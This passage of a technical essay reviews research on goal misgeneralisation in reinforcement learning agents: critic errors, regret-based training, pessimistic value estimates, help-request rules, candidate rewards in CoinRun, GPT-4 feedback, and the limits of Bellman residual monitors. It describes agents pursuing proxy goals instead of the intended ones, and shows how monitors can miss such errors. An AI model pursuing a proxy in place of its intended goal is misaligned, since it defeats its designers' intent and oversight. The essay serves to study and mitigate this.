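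$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\; e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\tau}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the most the model can expect to earn after choosing token $a$, with later penalties subtracted, and $V(s)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

$$Q(s,a) - V(s) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

If $\tau = 0.1$ and training has raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the token's advantage is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. We can also count the effect of the original model as part of the reward. The scores the network gives tokens before converting them to probabilities are then proportional to Q-values, apart from an added constant that can differ between states.

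This is the earlier result about implied rewards, applied to a policy that chooses partly at random. It has the same weakness, because any scores imply some reward. For a model trained only to predict text, one possible implied reward for each token is the logarithm of the token's probability. This reward only restates what the model does, so it gives no reason to think the model is estimating how well its response will turn out.

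The interpretation is more informative when we know the training reward and have reason to think the model is close to optimal for it. A researcher could then calculate the implied reward on new kinds of prompt and check whether it still matches the intended one. But a model that hadn't finished learning would also show a mismatch.

### From an error to a goal

The evidence shows that critics make large errors when training language models, and that these errors slow learning. It is still conjecture that they also lead to goal misgeneralisation. Kazemnejad, Li, Wei and their colleagues measured value errors, the direction of updates and accuracy on test problems, but none of them built a proxy into the training data and then removed it, as Koch and colleagues did by moving the coin.

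Training can reinforce a proxy even when there is no critic. Suppose that in GRPO training, correct responses usually begin by restating the question and wrong ones usually don't. Every token in a correct response gets the same credit, so training encourages the restatement along with the reasoning that solved the problem. If the restatement doesn't help, an accurate critic could reduce this effect by estimating the same chance of success before and after it, while an inaccurate one could strengthen the effect by estimating a higher chance after it.

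An experiment could separate these possibilities by training copies of one model on the same problems, with a proxy of this kind built into them. Some copies would rely heavily on a critic, some would use a critic only as a baseline, and others would use GRPO. If the copies that relied heavily on the critic followed the proxy more often than the others once it stopped correlating with correct answers, and the critic had also overvalued the proxy, the critic's error would be a likely cause. Correcting the critic in another set of copies would test this directly.

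## What reduces the problem, and at what cost?

Value estimates go wrong for different reasons, and most remedies address only one of them. Looking further ahead can outweigh an error, and continued learning can eventually correct it, but an agent that has no model of its environment and has stopped learning can do neither. For such an agent, engineers have to change the training or add safeguards around the trained agent.

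### Training on the situations that separate the goals

Ordinary training maximises average reward, so a proxy goal can survive if the levels that expose it are rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising the worst-case shortfall instead. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the gap between the best possible expected return in that level and the return the policy gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

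Minimax expected regret is the search for a policy whose largest average regret, over every possible mix $\Lambda$ of levels, is as small as it can be:

$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda\, G(\pi;\Lambda).$$

In the earlier example, the agent that always walks to the end of the corridor stayed within the training tolerance because the coin was rarely in cell 0. Its regret is 1 on a mix made up entirely of runs with the coin in cell 0, so the minimax objective rules it out.

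They prove (Theorem 2) that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return after the shift. A policy's worst-case regret is a maximum over mixes of levels, including the mix the agent meets after training, so the policy's regret there can't exceed it. That worst-case regret is at most $\varepsilon$ above the smallest achievable value, which is 0 because a policy that can observe which level it is in can act optimally in all of them. The proof doesn't use the proxy, so the designers don't need to know what it is.

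Designers must be able to train on the levels that distinguish the intended goal from others, and the reward must be correct on those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases. Worst-case training would then concentrate on the levels where the reward is least trustworthy. The guarantee also covers only the levels that the designers included among the possibilities, so it doesn't cover a corridor with an unforeseen door.

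The agent must also be able to tell the levels apart. If its input is only its own position, it has to act the same way in cell 1 wherever the coin is, so it can't have zero regret in both versions. For such agents, the possible loss grows by the difference between their unavoidable regret in the worst mix of levels and in the mix they actually meet.

Maximising the worst-case return sounds similar but works badly. The worst levels are the impossible ones, where every policy gets a return of 0, so the agent learns nothing from training on them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in a maze, unsolvable levels made up about 80% of the stored training levels in most runs, and the agents failed even in ordinary levels. Using regret avoids this problem because an impossible level has a regret of 0.

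### How well regret-based training works

Experiments in three small grid worlds tested the idea by varying the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The last column of the table gives the share at which ordinary training produced agents that pursued the true goal.

| Task | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
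| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The regret-based methods use an automatic adversary to choose levels. One of them, a robust form of prioritised level replay, stores 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent only on these. Another, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the new versions if their regret is high. In the cheese maze, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer. ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret succeeded in all three tasks at every share of distinguishing levels above zero.

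Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return, which is rarely available outside small grids. The practical estimate is the best return the agent has ever had in a level minus its current average. This underestimates regret when the agent has never done well in that level. The corridor agent that always walks to the end has never earned anything with the coin in cell 0, so its estimated regret is 0 − 0 = 0, although its true regret is 1. Something similar seems to have happened in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. An agent there rarely earns a high return by chance in the distinguishing levels.

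As distinguishing levels became rarer, each practical method reached a point where its agents pursued the proxy again. In tests of 122 cheese positions in one maze, some agents that coped with most positions still missed the cheese in others. When there were no distinguishing levels to begin with, the adversary could select them only if its random changes created them. A version of ACCEL that could move the cheese anywhere succeeded from that starting point. But someone had to decide to vary the cheese's position, just as someone had to think of moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels, which reduced the failure there.

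Regret-based training roughly doubled the running time, from 40 to 80 minutes in the two cheese tasks and from 60 to 110 in Keys and Chests, because the adversary needs extra runs to estimate regret. Using the extra time for ordinary training wouldn't have produced the same result. In the dish task, at the lowest shares, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training helped less than 200 million steps with most of the regret-based methods did.

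The dish task also gives some support to the earlier account of signal strength. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had encoded the dish in six channels of the agent's input and the cheese in one. With a single channel for each, even ordinary training was fairly robust when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding dish channels made ordinary training much more likely to produce agents that went for the dish, but had little effect on the results of the regret-based methods. All of these results describe the agents' behavior, so they don't show how the critics' estimates changed.

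### Pessimistic value estimates

If training can't cover the new situations, engineers can lower the agent's estimates for whatever it hasn't tried. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does this for agents that learn from recorded data. During training, the method lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the data and raises those of actions in the data. Under mild conditions, the estimated value of the agent's policy is then provably no higher than its true value.

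When the corridor recordings contained only steps to the right, the network gave a step left from cell 2 a value of 12, and the error spread to cells 1 and 0. A penalty of more than 3 would bring that value below 9, the value of going right. The targets for the earlier cells would then use the 9, and the error would stop spreading.

The penalty falls on good unfamiliar actions as well as bad ones. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a formula for the underestimate when the network makes no approximation errors of its own. It is the Pearson chi-squared divergence between the new policy $\pi$ and the policy $\pi_\beta$ that produced the data:

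$$\sum_a \frac{(\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_\beta(a \mid s))^2}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)}.$$

Suppose the recorded agent went left from a cell 10% of the time. The sum is about 0.11 for a policy that always goes right and 9 for one that always goes left. If left is the better choice, the agent may never learn this. The same paper reports that conservative Q-learning did worse on two simulated robots as the share of random behaviour in their data rose.

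Pessimism does not help when the coin has moved. An agent that observes only its position saw every cell during training, and from cell 2 it most often stepped right. A pessimistic method would therefore leave the estimate for stepping right at 9 and, if anything, lower the 7.29 estimate for stepping left, which now leads to the coin.

### Asking an expert

An agent could also hand control to someone more capable when it is unsure. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent on ordinary levels and a second, the expert, on levels with the coin placed at random. Then they ran the first agent on 1,000 random-coin levels and let the expert choose the action whenever a measure of uncertainty passed a threshold.

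Five of the measures used the agent's action probabilities to decide when it should ask for help, for example when no action had a high probability. All five improved on the agent's unaided score, but the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin, and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of a level. An anomaly detector did somewhat better, especially when it examined the agent's internal features instead of the image. None of these methods beat asking at random moments, which did about as well as the detector and much better than the five probability measures. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests worked because some came early in the level, before the agent had made its mistake.

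The corridor shows why the agent's uncertainty is a poor warning sign for this problem. Suppose the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\hat Q}$. In cell 2, with values of 9 and 7.29, it goes right 85% of the time. Its values don't depend on the coin, so it still goes right 85% of the time after the coin moves, and a threshold that triggered no request in training triggers none now. The agent's confidence depends only on the difference between the two estimates, so it doesn't indicate whether they track the right thing.

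Trinh and colleagues tested how much better a rule for requesting help could be by training two controllers directly on the random-coin levels, which a real designer couldn't do. Both far outperformed every other method and the expert playing alone. The controller given the raw image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal features called 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It seemed to call near ledges, where coins often lay.

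They conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin, so no request rule built on those features could respond to it. This may be too strong, because their anomaly detector used features from the network's second-to-last layer. If the controller did too, an earlier layer might still have held information about the coin. Mini and colleagues found that channels halfway through a maze network marked the cheese. Either way, a designer who monitors only the final features will miss any information that training has removed from them.

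Help also takes the expert's time, which this experiment didn't count. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) subtract a penalty from the agent's score for each step the expert takes. At the highest penalty, an agent that leaves everything to the expert scores about zero. Their rules for requesting help have to work with an expert that was not available during training, so they choose among rules by testing them with a deliberately undertrained agent as the novice and the fully trained agent as the expert. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments, covering more than 2,600 rules. No method was consistently best, and a large gap remained between the rules they found and the best possible ones. They attribute this gap to the simplicity of the rules rather than to the way they chose among them.

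### Keeping several goals open

When the training data fit more than one goal, an agent can keep several candidates. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) describes a family of methods that search for several hypotheses that all fit the training data, in the hope that one will also work in other environments. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) reports that its version helped image classifiers even when a misleading feature matched the correct label in every training example. Several earlier methods were no better than ordinary training in that case. The same situation occurs in CoinRun.

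In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to reward functions. Their agent, ACE, first learned in ordinary levels which images came with a reward. It then explored 50 levels with the coin moved, without receiving any reward, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each. The algorithm compared the two sets of images and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. One version of the agent pursued the average of the two. For the other version, a person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the correct reward, and the agent then trained on it for 100,000 steps in the new levels. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels.

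| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves and jumps to the right at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The first row shows how often an agent gets the coin just by passing through. The last agent owes some of its gain, perhaps, to practising in the new levels, which the ordinary agent didn't do. But practice at avoiding monsters wouldn't explain why, in one level, it turned back for a coin it had passed, while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the end wall.

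Armstrong and colleagues claim in their subtitle to solve goal misgeneralisation, but their agent missed the coin in 28% of levels. They don't say how often an agent trained on the true reward would succeed, so it is hard to know how many of those failures could be avoided. The algorithm is also proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how it produces its two candidate goals. It needs images from the changed environment before the agent acts there in earnest, and having a human choose between the candidates helps only if one of them is the right goal.

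Averaging the candidate rewards works when an agent can satisfy both. In the corridor with the coin in cell 0, the average reward is 5 for the coin and 5 for entering cell 4. From cell 2, fetching the coin and then walking to the end is worth 4.5 + 2.95 = 7.45, while going straight to the end is worth 4.5, so the agent gets the coin. If taking the coin also ended the episode, each goal would be worth 4.5 and the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

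### Feedback from a language model

A language model can supply the judgement instead of a person. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used the maze with the cheese in an upper-right region and varied the region's size. After two thirds of the training, they showed GPT-4 Turbo 300 of the agent's runs and asked how the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, the model identified that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart.

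They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere and had GPT-4 choose the better run in each of 1,800 pairs. GPT-4 tended to favour whichever run came second, so they asked about each pair in both orders. A reward model fitted to these choices replaced the original reward for the rest of training, which continued in the original mazes. The agent's score with the cheese placed anywhere rose for seven of the region sizes and matched ordinary training for the other three.

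GPT-4 could do this even though it solved only 10% of the mazes. It was 77% accurate at judging whether a given path reached the cheese. The reward model was usefully conservative. It identified only about half of GPT-4's clear preferences, but when it clearly preferred one run, it agreed with GPT-4 at least 95% of the time.

The method made no difference with the smallest region, where the cheese was always in the corner. Today's language models would probably judge the runs better, but that alone wouldn't help in this case. The agent never trained in a maze where the corner and the cheese were in different places, so even a perfect reward function would have rewarded it for going to the corner. Nait El Barj and Sautory deliberately excluded such mazes to represent cases where designers can't change the training environment. If they can, training in the mazes that GPT-4 suggested would be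 simpler.

### Monitoring the Bellman residual

If prevention fails, an engineer might still catch the error early. The Bellman residual seems suited to this because a monitor can calculate it after each step from the reward and the agent's own estimates.

In the corridor with the moved coin, the residual is 0 when the greedy agent steps right from cell 2, and 10 when it enters the empty cell 4. The 10 is a clear sign of the error, but by then the episode is over and the coin is still in cell 0. The old estimates are consistent with one another along the corridor, so the residual can't reveal the error until the expected reward fails to arrive. Stepping onto the coin would also reveal it, but the agent never takes that step.

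The monitor detects this error at the end of the level, which is also when the CoinRun agent asked for help. That is early enough if the agent will repeat the task and someone can stop it or let it resume learning, but too late if the first failure does lasting damage. The monitor also needs the true reward, which designers often can't supply once an agent is in use.

A small residual is weak evidence that an estimate is right. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, studied estimates of a fixed policy's value, for which they call the residual the Bellman error. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the estimated and true values, then

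$$\text{Bellman error} = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,\Delta(s',a').$$

Value errors in the same direction largely cancel when the Bellman error is calculated. At a discount of 0.99, estimates that are all 100 too high have a Bellman error of 1 everywhere. Estimates that are off by 1 in random directions also have a Bellman error of 1 on average. An average Bellman error of 1 can therefore mean an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. The shuttling corridor agent had the same kind of error. Its estimates were 3 too high in every cell, but the Bellman error was only 0.3 in most of them.

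Missing data make the problem worse. Suppose a log contains steps right from cells 0, 1 and 2 but not the last step onto the coin. Estimates of 72.9, 81, 90 and 100 have a Bellman error of 0 on every logged step, even though they are all ten times too high. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that whenever the data lack a step that the policy might take, infinitely many wrong estimates can have zero Bellman error on the data.

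They also found the mismatch in standard test environments. They trained value estimates on a million steps recorded from the policy being evaluated. A method that directly minimised the Bellman error achieved the lowest Bellman error, but its values were less accurate than those of an iterative method. When the data came from a different policy, the direct method could bring the Bellman error close to zero and still leave large value errors, even on the recorded steps.
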